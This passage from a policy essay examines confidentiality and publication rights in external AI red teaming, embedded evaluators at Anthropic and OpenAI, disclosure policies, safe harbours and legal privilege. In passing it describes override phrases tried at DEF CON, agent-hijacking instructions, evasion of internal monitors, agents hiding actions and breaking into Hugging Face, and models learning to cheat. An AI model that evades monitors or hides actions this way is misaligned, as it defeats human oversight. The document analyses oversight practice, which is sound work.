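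People who found security flaws on their own had somewhat better terms. OpenAI's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy*, also from 2023, promised them a safe harbour if they kept the details confidential until the company's security team authorised release, which OpenAI aimed to do within 90 days. Coordinated disclosure usually lets a finder publish once the deadline passes, but OpenAI's 90 days were only a target. A researcher who deliberately published on day 91 without permission would have risked losing the protection.

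Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of the security company Luta Security, criticized the bounty's ban on disclosure. She told TechTarget that the best researchers refuse to sign such agreements when pay is not guaranteed. She also argued that the public should know about flaws a company chooses not to fix. That objection is hard to answer, because secrecy is usually justified as giving the developer time to fix the flaw. The bounty excluded jailbreaks. OpenAI considered them too diffuse to fix one by one and asked people to report them through a separate form.

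By 2025 OpenAI was giving organisations such as METR and Apollo Research early versions of its models, but it still did much of the publishing. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), the company said it reported outside testers' findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant", which left the company to decide what was relevant.

### Reviews of unredacted reports

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports give readers an outside opinion on whether the redacted passages matter. For a report on sabotage by its models, Anthropic gave METR (2025) both the redacted and unredacted drafts, along with other non-public evidence in writing and in conversation. METR then published a review that covered both the argument and the redactions. METR (2026) did the same for Claude Opus 4.6, again with access to an unredacted version.

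This works only for passages that a company has written and then removed. A company can keep as much from the public by never putting it in the report, and a rule about redactions does not cover that. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concerns another part of Anthropic's reporting, for which Anthropic did not ask METR to comment on any redactions. The section relied heavily on evidence that Anthropic had only summarised, including internal test suites and a staff survey. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

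For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the evaluator METR got access to the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and the companies answered questions about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies approved which non-public facts could appear in the public report. METR then wrote the public report without needing anyone's approval of the text. This arrangement protects an evaluator's judgement, but it can leave readers with too few facts to check the conclusions. Charnock and colleagues add that the report omits some supporting context without marking each omission.

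### The negotiations of October 2026

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that outside assessors should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, published on 13 October, cited two people familiar with private talks who said that both companies were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish as late as 5 October. One of them said that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on by 8 October.

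The companies said they feared that assessors would carry secrets to rivals. They discussed having staff watch the assessors at work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that the information an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk can be information the company regards as crucial intellectual property. For example, details of the training process may explain why a model learned to cheat, but they may also help a competitor build a better model. A rule that simply exempts trade secrets can't settle this conflict, because someone still has to decide whether protecting the secret or assessing the risk takes priority.

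This anonymous account of the negotiation deserves some caution, but the companies' replies partly support it. Anthropic said that the report did not accurately characterise all its discussions, and that evaluators it already knew controlled their methods, conclusions and publications. It reserved a right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI denied seeking approval over full texts. It said that its standard practice was to redact confidential information and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. In at least one case, the summer's review of OpenAI's agent monitoring, METR and Redwood were not free to do so.

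Reuters also saw an existing contract that can bar a firm from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Such clauses are common in business, but in an embedded assessment nearly everything an assessor learns may count as confidential, which would let the company veto the publication of almost any finding.

METR published its own proposed conditions on 14 October. It asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. In September, more than 200 researchers had signed an open letter from evaluators calling for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

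Anthropic announced its terms the next day. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers:

- Tier one is for narrowly scoped investigations, and the evaluator needs Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, works on these terms.
- Tier two gives the evaluator more information and the right to publish without approval. Anthropic may redact, and the evaluator may challenge a redaction in public.
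- Tier three combines similar publication rights with employee-like access. METR has six people working on these terms.

METR's team has company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto the team's findings about risks, incidents or company practices, and it can insist on redactions only within narrow categories. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic fixed these categories in advance. Customer data, legally privileged material and the design of the models stay off limits. Anthropic withholds the design because evaluators may also work for other companies, though it says it will generally try to share such details when the stakes justify it.

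The right to contest a redaction has limited power. METR can tell readers that it thinks a cut is excessive, but it cannot reveal the missing text, and the published terms don't provide for a neutral person to read the passage and rule on it. The public would learn only that the two sides disagree. This is still much better than a hidden redaction, because readers know where to be suspicious and Anthropic's reputation suffers somewhat for each cut it can't defend.

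### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's post, in which the company promised access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including training data, source code and monitoring systems. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Transluce will examine the company's alignment tests, and Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training.

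Apollo published its terms in the most detail. Six of its researchers will spend four months studying whether models could work covertly against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI may withhold information for reasons of technical feasibility, security or intellectual property, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable. The same principle applies to redactions, and Apollo may explain how they affect its conclusions.

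Apollo says it can't publish what its researchers hear from OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently, according to a statement quoted by the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may say so. Suppose an engineer mentions that the team switched off a monitor for a week. Apollo could search the logs for proof. If it lacked access to those logs and OpenAI refused to confirm the story, readers would learn only that a refusal had limited Apollo's conclusions. The rule keeps rumours out of the report, but it also gives OpenAI considerable control over evidence known only to its employees.

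Critics compared these arrangements with the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised evaluators in September. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

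Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI often approves the individual members of the assessors' teams. The magazine also cites a footnote in which OpenAI concedes that METR's work will be "less expansive" than METR had proposed. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, so the magazine isn't a neutral observer, but OpenAI wrote the footnote itself. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors and the fact that OpenAI hired them without being forced to. He thinks the programme plausibly satisfies the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026, but not Altman's pledge. The accord is easy to satisfy because it called for independent evaluation without specifying how companies should arrange it.

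The critics are right about access, because an employee who could speak only to approved colleagues and could not read their messages would struggle to do the job. But Apollo's publication terms are better than those METR and Redwood accepted at OpenAI in the summer, because Apollo can tell readers how the redactions affected its findings.

### Four levels of publication

Charnock and colleagues distinguish four levels of public disclosure. At the first, nobody outside learns that the review happened. The second discloses only that it took place, its purpose and its dates. The third is a summary report, which gives the scope, main findings, access, limitations and recommendations, but little of the evidence. The fourth is a detailed report, which adds the methods, evidence and reasoning so that readers can judge whether the conclusions follow.

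Publishing more detail takes more work and is more likely to expose a flaw. Secrecy makes developers more willing to take part, but a statement that says only that a review took place can mislead, because people may assume the company passed. Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed reports at least every quarter, with narrow redaction rights and with the evaluator in full editorial control.

| Arrangement | Who controls publication | Level |
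|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's red-team network and bug bounty, 2023 | OpenAI | No information from the tester, by default |
| METR's Frontier Risk Report | METR, using facts the companies cleared | Detailed |
| METR and Redwood on the Hugging Face incident | The evaluators, subject to wide redaction rights | Detailed |
| METR and Redwood on OpenAI's monitoring | The evaluators, within an agreed summary and subject to redaction | Summary |
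| Anthropic, tier one | Anthropic | Whatever Anthropic approves |
| Anthropic, tiers two and three | The evaluator, subject to redactions it may contest | Up to detailed |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Apollo, subject to redaction and attestation | Detailed, if the evidence survives |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Goodfire, which writes mainly for OpenAI's researchers | A summary at most, on present plans |
| METR and Transluce at OpenAI | Reports to follow | Depends on how much evidence they print |

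These levels describe what is published or planned for publication, but the contract may guarantee much less. In the investigation of how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI could redact any non-public information beyond an agreed description of the scope and terms. METR and Redwood were therefore guaranteed the right to publish little more than that description, and they could publish their detailed report only because OpenAI chose not to redact more. SecureBio has published a pilot review of an Anthropic report, but tier one gives it no right to publish the next review.

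Some contracts might include what Charnock and colleagues call an exit clause, which lets the developer block publication of the findings as long as it discloses the purpose and dates of the review. The clause may persuade a nervous company to take part. But a company has the most reason to use it when the findings are bad, so published reports would be more favourable, on average, than the full set of reviews. Readers could correct for this only if they counted the blocked reports, which is why the required disclosure matters.

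### Why evaluators may soften their findings

An evaluator that is free to publish may still hold back, and the most familiar reason is money. METR's *Featured Research* page states that it takes no payment for risk assessments, though developers give it access and free use of their models. The AI-assisted analysis of the Hugging Face incident alone used about $400,000 of model time. Anthropic wants its evaluators to hold no equity in the company and not to depend on it financially or operationally. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined, but he still thinks its assessment looks much like contract work.

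The developer's choice of evaluator can affect the published record even if every evaluator is honest, because competent people may judge the same ambiguous evidence more or less severely. If a company picks whoever has judged such cases most mildly in the past, its reports will be milder than the field's average without anyone editing them. The timing of a review can also favor the developer. Charnock and colleagues warn that developers who commission reviews at will may do so when they expect good results.

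The hope of being invited back is harder to regulate, partly because it can influence people with good motives. Suppose an evaluator expects eight more quarterly reviews at a company and thinks one harsh paragraph would reduce the chance of each by a tenth. On average, the evaluator would lose 0.8 of a review by including the paragraph. An evaluator who believes that its reviews prevent serious harm could sincerely decide that a gentler paragraph is the responsible choice. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

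METR and Redwood have described this pressure in their own work. They told readers of their Hugging Face report that they had edited its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback. They also said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had influenced their judgement calls when drafting, editing and redacting it. They stood by the findings and said that, apart from the redactions, they had removed nothing important to their conclusions. The admission is strong evidence that the pressure exists, because it reflects poorly on the evaluators, but outsiders cannot measure how much the tone changed.

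Evaluators still publish unwelcome results. METR reported that basic attacks on Anthropic's internal monitors were "extremely effective and robust", and its summary with Redwood disclosed a flaw that could have let OpenAI's agents hide hundreds of actions. But Anthropic's tiers add a new incentive for caution. The company has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after SecureBio's current review, which Anthropic will have read before it decides. Nothing suggests that SecureBio has softened its findings.

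Charnock and colleagues suggest several remedies from nuclear power, banking and auditing. Evaluators could disclose their conflicts of interest, rotate between reviews, and wait before taking a job at a company they have assessed or at one of its rivals. Each remedy is burdensome in a field with so few qualified people, and a newcomer has to learn the developer's systems from scratch. Where rotation isn't practical, they propose that the evaluators' off-site colleagues periodically review the findings. That may be difficult at Anthropic because, according to Clubic, even METR researchers who work with the company on other projects have no access to the embedded team's work.

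## Does red teaming work best in confidence? The argument and its objections

The restrictions that evaluators accept would be easier to defend if secrecy made red teaming itself more effective. The argument that it does has four premises:

1. Deep access to a model exposes trade secrets, so developers grant it only in confidence.
2. Attackers can exploit a published flaw before the developer fixes it.
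3. Staff and testers speak more freely in private.
4. Published test material ends up in the training data of later models and loses its value.

Each premise is at least partly true, and supporters of open testing accept some of the argument. The organisers of a large public exercise in 2023 conceded that security and intellectual property sometimes make closed-door testing necessary, in a summary that OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) reprints. The two sides disagree about how much has to stay secret, from whom and for how long.

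### Deep access and trade secrets

Developers have good reason to demand confidentiality about training code and other secrets that an assessor may see, but it doesn't follow that the findings must stay confidential too.

Some developers give outsiders substantial access without requiring confidentiality. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Supporting External Safety Research* (2025), DeepSeek, Meta and Zhipu AI had published the weights of their frontier models by July 2025, so anyone could study the models' internals without signing an agreement. Google DeepMind and xAI had published weights only for less advanced models. OpenAI let the public train one of its models further through an interface, and Anthropic had given one outside researcher, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, the same access as an employee. So the premise mainly describes companies that keep their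 best weights secret. It also partly applies to the others, because outsiders can't learn about a company's internal tests or monitoring systems from its weights.

METR's agreement with Anthropic is a better counterexample, because it combines employee-like access with a right to publish, subject only to narrow redactions. If one frontier developer can protect its secrets this way, the others can't claim that they must control the findings in order to grant deep access. They can still refuse to grant it, and redaction doesn't help much when the secret itself explains the flaw.

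Even direct rivals may be able to test each other's models. In September 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were negotiating a legally binding agreement to do so, according to Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other’s AI models*. A key condition was that neither company would retain the other's data. They were discussing only the access that paying customers get, so the talks provide little evidence about deep access. But the condition on data addresses the worry about secrets directly, and much more narrowly than a ban on publishing findings would.

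### Publishing a flaw before anyone can fix it

Software companies and security researchers normally deal with the danger of early publication through coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the vendor first and publishes after a fix or a deadline. This works well when the vendor can repair the flaw completely and the finder knows which products have it, but neither condition is safe to assume with AI models.

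Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, deals with the first difficulty by sorting flaws into two categories. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* defines a security vulnerability as a reproducible flaw that people widely agree is undesirable, that could give malicious actors meaningful help in causing near-term harm, and that has a specific, feasible technical fix. A small minority of weaknesses in a model's safeguards, such as universal jailbreaks, count as security vulnerabilities. Developers hear about security vulnerabilities before the public does. Transluce classes most of the other problems it finds as behavioural flaws, such as patterns that make a model unreliable or harm its users' wellbeing.

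The distinction makes sense. If a chatbot encourages users' delusions, there is no attacker to exploit the details, and a delay would only keep users from protecting themselves. But a dangerous flaw with no feasible fix doesn't fit well into either category. For example, developers have made hidden instructions that hijack an AI agent less likely to succeed, but they haven't eliminated the problem. A 90-day deadline doesn't help if the flaw remains after 90 days, and permanent silence would leave customers connecting the agent to their email without knowing the risk.

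A finder in that position can publish that the attack exists, which products it affects and what precautions help, while withholding the text that makes it work. This still gives attackers a hint. How much the hint matters depends on how hard the attack is to find again. AISI developed its universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 in six hours, so keeping a flaw of that kind secret probably wouldn't delay attackers for long.

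The other difficulty is that rivals' models may share a flaw. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a competition in which more than 400 participants made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 frontier models, and succeeded at least once against every model. Some families of attack worked across many models and scenarios, possibly because the models share a weakness in how they follow instructions. Attacks that beat the more robust models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones, but not the other way around.

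This creates a problem that a developer can't solve alone. The company with the strongest defences receives the reports that are most dangerous to other companies' customers. If it fixes the flaw quietly, those customers stay exposed without knowing it. If it publishes once its own fix is ready, it may give attackers a method that works on its competitors' models. The finder or a neutral body therefore has to warn the other developers before anything becomes public. Each additional recipient makes a leak more likely, and a developer that has published its model's weights can't fix copies that people have already downloaded.

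So the second premise justifies a delay and, for some attacks, withholding the method indefinitely. It also counts against the most common form of confidentiality, in which only the developer that commissioned the test learns the result.

### Candour in private

How much candour matters depends on what the red team is examining. Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2025) interviewed 26 people and observed three public events for *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*. They report that most red teaming of generative AI consists of prompting a model, by hand or automatically. This works without anyone confiding in the tester. They want red teams to examine the organisation that built the model as well, because in other fields this has often revealed the gaps that lead to failures. Somebody has to tell the assessor if, for example, a team skipped a review to meet a deadline, because prompting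 the model won't reveal it.

No published study appears to measure whether people at AI companies say more when the results will stay private. They probably do, since an admission could get an engineer fired or be used in court. Aviation has long protected people who report their own errors for much the same reason.

But the engineer needs protection for themselves. An assessor can interview staff alone and publish what they revealed without naming them. In a small team, colleagues may still guess who talked, so the assessor may have to drop identifying details or find the same fact in the company's logs. These precautions are inconvenient, but they keep much less from the public than a secret report would.

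A promise of secrecy can also make testers less frank. A contractor bound by a nondisclosure agreement can report any finding to the developer but to no one else. If the developer ignores a serious finding, the contractor must either stay silent or break the contract.

### Test material that leaks into training

Well-known attacks do lose their value as tests. At the hacker convention DEF CON in August 2023, contestants tried 580 times to make chatbots misbehave by telling them to ignore their previous instructions. The Washington Post's *Hackers Competed To Uncover AI Chatbots’ Weaknesses. Here’s What They Found* (2024) reports that the trick, already familiar, never worked. If the attempts were independent, its true success rate was probably below about 0.5%. A benchmark of only that trick would have given near-perfect scores to models that other contestants broke with simple questions.

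Training a model to resist a published attack doesn't make users less safe, but it makes the model's robustness harder to measure. The score goes up, and nobody can tell whether the model resists attacks in general or only the ones it has seen. CAISI notes that models have become more robust to known, fixed attacks and recommends competitions partly for this reason, since participants keep inventing new attacks.

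The fourth premise is therefore a good reason to keep test prompts private, but not to keep findings private. A tester can publish a model's failure rate and describe the kind of failure without printing the prompts. Ordinary confidentiality also doesn't stop the prompts from leaking into training, because the developer may run the test itself or receive all the prompts afterwards. Preventing this requires withholding some prompts from the developer, which makes the remaining flaws harder to fix. Outsiders also can't check withheld prompts for mistakes, so an independent body would have to hold them and vouch for their quality.

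### Does secrecy speed up repairs?

The four premises leave "best" undefined. A red-teaming programme could aim to find the most flaws, to get the most flaws fixed, or to warn the most people who might be affected. Confidentiality serves the last aim worst, almost by definition, unless the developer tells its rivals and customers what was found. Its effect on repairs is less obvious, and the best evidence comes from ordinary software.

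Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, found that public disclosure of a flaw raised the instantaneous probability that the vendor would release a patch by nearly two and a half times. For example, if a vendor had a 1% chance of patching a given flaw each day, half of its flaws would have a patch after about 69 days. At 2.5% a day, this would take about 27 days.

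Unadjusted patching times can make private disclosure look more effective than it is. The Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016), a blog post, re-analysed data from 2001 to 2003 that Arora and colleagues had made available. Of 2,242 records, 2,081 ended in a patch. Before adjustment, vendors patched privately reported flaws sooner than public ones. The blogger suggests this is because finders tend to report the most dangerous flaws privately, and vendors fix those first. After adjusting for severity, year and type of vendor, the blogger concluded that patches took 35% longer under private disclosure, or 63% longer in a later version of the model.

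That conclusion seems to have the sign reversed. The blogger used a Cox model, which estimates the rate at which patches arrive, so a positive coefficient for private disclosure means faster patching. For a flaw of average severity, the published coefficients imply that private disclosure multiplied the rate by about 2.8 in 2001, 1.4 in 2002 and 0.7 in 2003. Only the last figure fits the claim that secrecy slows vendors. The blogger also describes the model's quality as very poor, so the re-analysis is weak evidence for either side. The original study deserves more weight, but the disagreement is a reason not to treat its estimate as universal.

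Applying that estimate to AI models would be risky in any case. Arora and colleagues measured how soon a patch appeared, which is a fair proxy for a repair in software. But an AI developer under public pressure can block the reported prompt within a day without fixing the underlying weakness. Publication after a fix, however, is less dangerous for a hosted model than for software, because the developer can update every user at once, while software customers may take months to install a patch.

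In the economic model in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, a public-interest body such as CERT/CC, which coordinates reports of software flaws, can choose how long a flaw stays private. That choice affects both how quickly the vendor produces a patch and how good the patch is. For AI models, this suggests a short deadline when a small change will do and a longer one when the developer has to redesign its safeguards. Either deadline would keep some of the pressure that publication creates, which the ban on disclosure in OpenAI's 2023 bug bounty removed.

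### What the public found at DEF CON

The 2023 exercise at DEF CON was the first big test of whether an open setting finds flaws that private teams miss. A White House account, *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* (Mislove, 2023), calls it the first public event of its kind. According to *Generative Red Team Challenge Initial Data*, 2,244 people took part, including 220 students whom one organiser flew in from 18 states. They exchanged 164,208 messages with the models in 17,469 conversations. The organisers hid who had made the eight models. Participants chose challenges from a list, attacked the models and submitted their best results to judges.

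| What participants tried to get | Share of submissions judged successful |
|---|---|
| Faulty mathematics | 76% |
| False geography | 61% |
| A hidden credit card number, or administrator rights on a fictitious network | More than half |
| False legal information | 45% |
| Overcorrection for bias | 40% |
| A claim that some group of people is less valuable | 24% |
| Excuses for human rights violations | 20% |

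The Washington Post reports these rates only for the 2,702 results that participants chose to submit, about one for every six or seven conversations. They don't mean that three out of four attempts to get bad mathematics succeeded.

The contestants needed little hacking. Their most reliable method was to ask a question that contained a false claim. One contestant asked about the economic effects of Qatar being the world's biggest iron producer, and the chatbot replied with details of the country's high-quality ore, although Qatar is not a significant producer. Ordinary users often make such mistakes innocently. A professional team working through a list of forbidden outputs could easily overlook this weakness.

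The testers' varied backgrounds also helped. CyberScoop's *Fifty minutes to hack ChatGPT* describes a German-speaking doctoral student who found that the models were more likely to state false facts confidently in German than in English. A community leader from Tulsa found that one model praised an early Oklahoma politician for supporting Native Americans but left out his role in passing racist laws. Michael Sellitto of Anthropic told CyberScoop that a company can't red-team at scale internally and needs people from different backgrounds.

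*SG AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026 Key Observations* (2026), published by Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, gives a starker example from a later exercise. Extracting protected information took 58 techniques and a little over an hour in English, but one simple question worked immediately in Khmer. IMDA suggests that the model was trained on less Khmer and didn't connect "special words" with the secret it was supposed to keep. A team without a Khmer speaker would have been unlikely to notice this weakness.

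DEF CON was much less useful for judging or repairing any particular product. Some companies supplied research models with little safety training, while others supplied systems with extra layers of protection, so the overall rates don't describe any real product. The judges sometimes disagreed about what counted as a failure. When a model said that doctors have more value than people in other professions, some judges took this to mean only that the profession is valuable to society, while others counted it as ranking people. Participants also had too little time and access to chain minor flaws together, as CAISI did with ChatGPT Agent. The full report came out in April 2024, about eight months after the event.

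The event was not completely open either. The White House had to get involved to persuade the companies to take part, and a comparison of their models was likely to remain off limits. Sven Cattell, the founder of the AI Village, which hosted the exercise, told CyberScoop that the agreements were "more constraining than I'd like". This gives the first premise some support, because the companies insisted on conditions even though participants saw only the models' outputs. Singh and colleagues raise the different objection that public events let people evaluate systems that companies have already built but give them no say in systems still in development. They consider public education an important achievement of such events.

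The organisers changed the format in 2024. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024) describes that year's event as less flashy and more procedural, intended to simulate a realistic evaluation rather than collect one-off prompts.

No published study appears to compare confidential and open red teaming directly. Existing exercises can't provide that comparison because they differ in nearly every respect. The government teams of 2025 had experts, months of time and internal documents, while the DEF CON crowd was large and varied. A fair comparison would give equally skilled teams the same model, access and hours, and vary only who learns the results. Until then, the most natural reading of the evidence is that private teams with deep access find complicated flaws and large, mixed crowds find common ones. Access and the number of participants would explain that difference even if secrecy contributed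 nothing.

### Protection for uninvited testers

The participants at DEF CON had the companies' permission, but many people who find flaws in released models do not. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) lists discoveries by outside researchers, including attacks in languages with little training data and ways to remove a model's safeguards through the developer's own training service. The leading companies' terms of service prohibited independent research into most sensitive flaws. Researchers who broke those terms risked a lawsuit or, more probably, losing the account they needed to continue their work.

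Longpre and colleagues asked companies to make two promises. A legal safe harbour would commit a company not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow its disclosure policy. A technical safe harbour would commit it not to suspend their accounts for that research. They suggested that universities or nonprofits could decide which accounts deserve protection, or that companies could offer a transparent appeal to researchers they had suspended.

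Longpre and colleagues draw their evidence of harm mostly from informal discussions among themselves and with other colleagues. They describe researchers who chose milder attacks to stay out of trouble, or who shared sensitive results only with close contacts because they didn't know what they could publish. These researchers stand to benefit from the proposal, and the paper doesn't estimate how much work was never done. It does cite a case in which a company suspended researchers' accounts without warning or a chance to appeal. If fear has the effect they describe, restrictive terms keep some findings from the developer as well as the public.

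The main objection is that criminals can call themselves researchers, so every exemption from account bans weakens a real defence. Letting a university vouch for people reduces this risk, but it brings back some of the favouritism that Longpre and colleagues criticise, since a talented outsider may know nobody at a university. The legal promise they propose is easier to defend, because it removes no technical protection and still requires the researcher to follow the company's disclosure rules.

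Companies were slow to respond. Several already protected security research in 2024 but, as AI as Normal Technology's *A safe harbor for AI evaluation and red teaming* points out, not research on safety or trustworthiness. Meta and Anthropic also reserved sole discretion to decide who had acted in good faith. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) reported in February that no major developer offered comprehensive protection. A policy that IBM (2025) published that month covered good-faith testing for "a security flaw or vulnerability", so someone studying a chatbot's racial bias could not be sure of being protected.

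The broadest offer so far came from HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties for others, which introduced a safe harbour specifically for AI research in January 2026 (HackerOne, 2026). A company that adopts it promises not to take legal action over good-faith research, to grant limited exemptions from its terms of service, and to support researchers if third parties bring claims. The promise covers only systems the company owns or controls. HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* also requires researchers to report their work while the company's programme is active.

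This comes close to the legal half of the 2024 proposal. An exemption from the terms of service should also remove the usual ground for suspending an account, though HackerOne makes no explicit promise about suspensions in its announcement. It isn't clear how many companies have signed up. The announcement mentions Anthropic as a customer, but that doesn't mean Anthropic adopted the safe harbour.

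Anthropic's policy, as CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* describes it, is a form of coordinated disclosure. The company supports researchers' right to publish vulnerabilities and asks to coordinate the timing. But it defines good faith as testing "for the sole purpose" of identifying a reportable vulnerability, and it expects researchers to do no more than the minimum needed to prove that one exists. That limit suits someone who has found a security flaw in a server, but a researcher who wants to know how often a model fails has to repeat the failure many times.

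In March 2026, OpenAI added a bounty for safety problems to its existing one for security flaws, which had by then rewarded 409 flaws, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns*. The new bounty covers attacks that hijack an AI agent, but Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI’s models misbehave and earn a reward* (2026) reports that they must work at least half the time. An attack that works one time in five wouldn't qualify, although an attacker with ten independent attempts would have an 89% chance of succeeding at least once. The public programme still excludes jailbreaks, but OpenAI occasionally runs private campaigns for some of the most dangerous kinds, such as those concerning biological weapons, and researchers must apply to join.

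## How a recorded flaw can be used in court, and what legal privilege does

A report of a flaw, whether it comes through a bounty or from the developer's own staff, is potential evidence. If the flaw later harms someone, that person's lawyers can use the report to argue that the developer knew of the danger and did too little about it. US companies have two main ways to keep such a document from an opponent in court: attorney-client privilege and work-product protection. Neither suits routine safety testing well, and the steps companies take to qualify for them can make the testing less useful.

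### What a written finding proves

In the United States, a person who sues a company for negligence must show, broadly, that it failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused them harm. What counts as reasonable depends partly on whether the company could have foreseen the danger. Suppose a chatbot encourages a user to hurt himself and his family sues. Without documents, both sides would need experts to argue about what a careful developer would have expected. But if a red team had reported six months earlier that the model's safeguards failed in long conversations, the family could use that report to prove that the company foresaw the danger. They would still have to prove that this flaw caused the harm and that a reasonable developer would have fixed it.

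A red-team report is most damaging to a developer that did not fix the flaw it recorded. Many states allow punitive damages, extra money meant to punish the defendant, against a company that consciously disregarded a serious danger, and a report of an unfixed flaw is an obvious way to prove that it did. A developer that fixed the flaw promptly can use the same report in its own defence.

A company that fixes only some of its recorded flaws is in a more awkward position. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) quotes a data breach lawyer who does not want investigators to put nine recommendations in writing, because the client might follow only three and one of the other six might have prevented the next breach. A red team can easily put a developer in the same position by finding more flaws than the developer can fix before release. *Applying legal privilege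 protection for red teaming, assessing generative AI systems* (Eichen, Leong and Chuks-Okeke) warns that good red teaming leaves a considerable paper trail. Opponents in court may search it for flaws that the company knew about and cannot show it acted on.

A developer that avoids testing can still be liable, because negligence covers dangers it should have known about. A plaintiff can argue that a careful developer would have run the test. That argument gets stronger as testing becomes normal, because a developer will have to explain why it skipped a test that its rivals all run. But the plaintiff must also show what the test would have found, which is harder than producing a report by the developer's own staff. Not knowing about a flaw may lower the risk of punitive damages while leaving the developer exposed to an ordinary negligence claim. That advantage could disappear if an email shows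 that managers cancelled the test to avoid learning the answer.

US law gives some protection to repairs. Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which Schwarcz and colleagues discuss as a model for reform, plaintiffs generally cannot use a safety measure taken after an injury to prove that the company was at fault. But the rule does not cover an earlier report of the same flaw, and most red teaming happens before anyone is hurt.

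### Two protections and how to lose them

Before a trial, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, a process called discovery. Attorney-client privilege lets a company withhold confidential communications made to get or give legal advice. It can extend to a technical expert whose help the lawyer needs in order to advise. Work-product protection covers documents that lawyers, clients or their consultants prepare because they reasonably expect a lawsuit. Schwarcz and colleagues describe the tests as vague and the results as hard to predict, but judges tend to ask much the same questions:

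1. **Who commissioned and supervised the work?** A company has a better chance if outside lawyers hired the expert after an incident and really directed the work. Adding "at the direction of counsel" to an existing contract may not be enough.
2. **What was the work for?** Many courts grant privilege only if legal advice was the main purpose. For work product, they often ask whether the company would have produced much the same document without the prospect of a lawsuit.
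3. **Who has seen it?** A company can forfeit privilege, or "waive" it, by showing the document to any outsider who doesn't share its legal interests. Work-product protection usually survives unless the document reaches an opponent. Courts disagree about whether giving a document to a regulator forfeits either protection against private plaintiffs.
4. **Does the opponent need it?** A plaintiff can overcome work-product protection by showing a substantial need for the material and no reasonable way to get its equivalent elsewhere.

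Neither protection covers the underlying facts. If an engineer learned of a flaw only from a privileged report, the other side's lawyers can still question the engineer about the flaw.

Tests that a company runs before anything goes wrong seldom qualify for privilege. Premera Blue Cross, a health insurer that suffered a breach in 2015, tried to withhold technology audits from 2013 and 2014. The court rejected the attempt because the audits were part of its normal business, even though lawyers had supervised them. But in a similar dispute, the restaurant company Arby's had hired a consultant solely to help its lawyer decide whether the company complied with the payment card industry's security standard, and the court held that their communications were privileged.

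### The Capital One report

In 2019 an intruder stole the personal data of about 100 million Capital One bank customers. The dispute over the investigator's report became the best-known modern test of these rules in cybersecurity. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia sets out the facts in its opinion of 25 June 2020, *In re Capital One Consumer Data Security Breach Litigation*.

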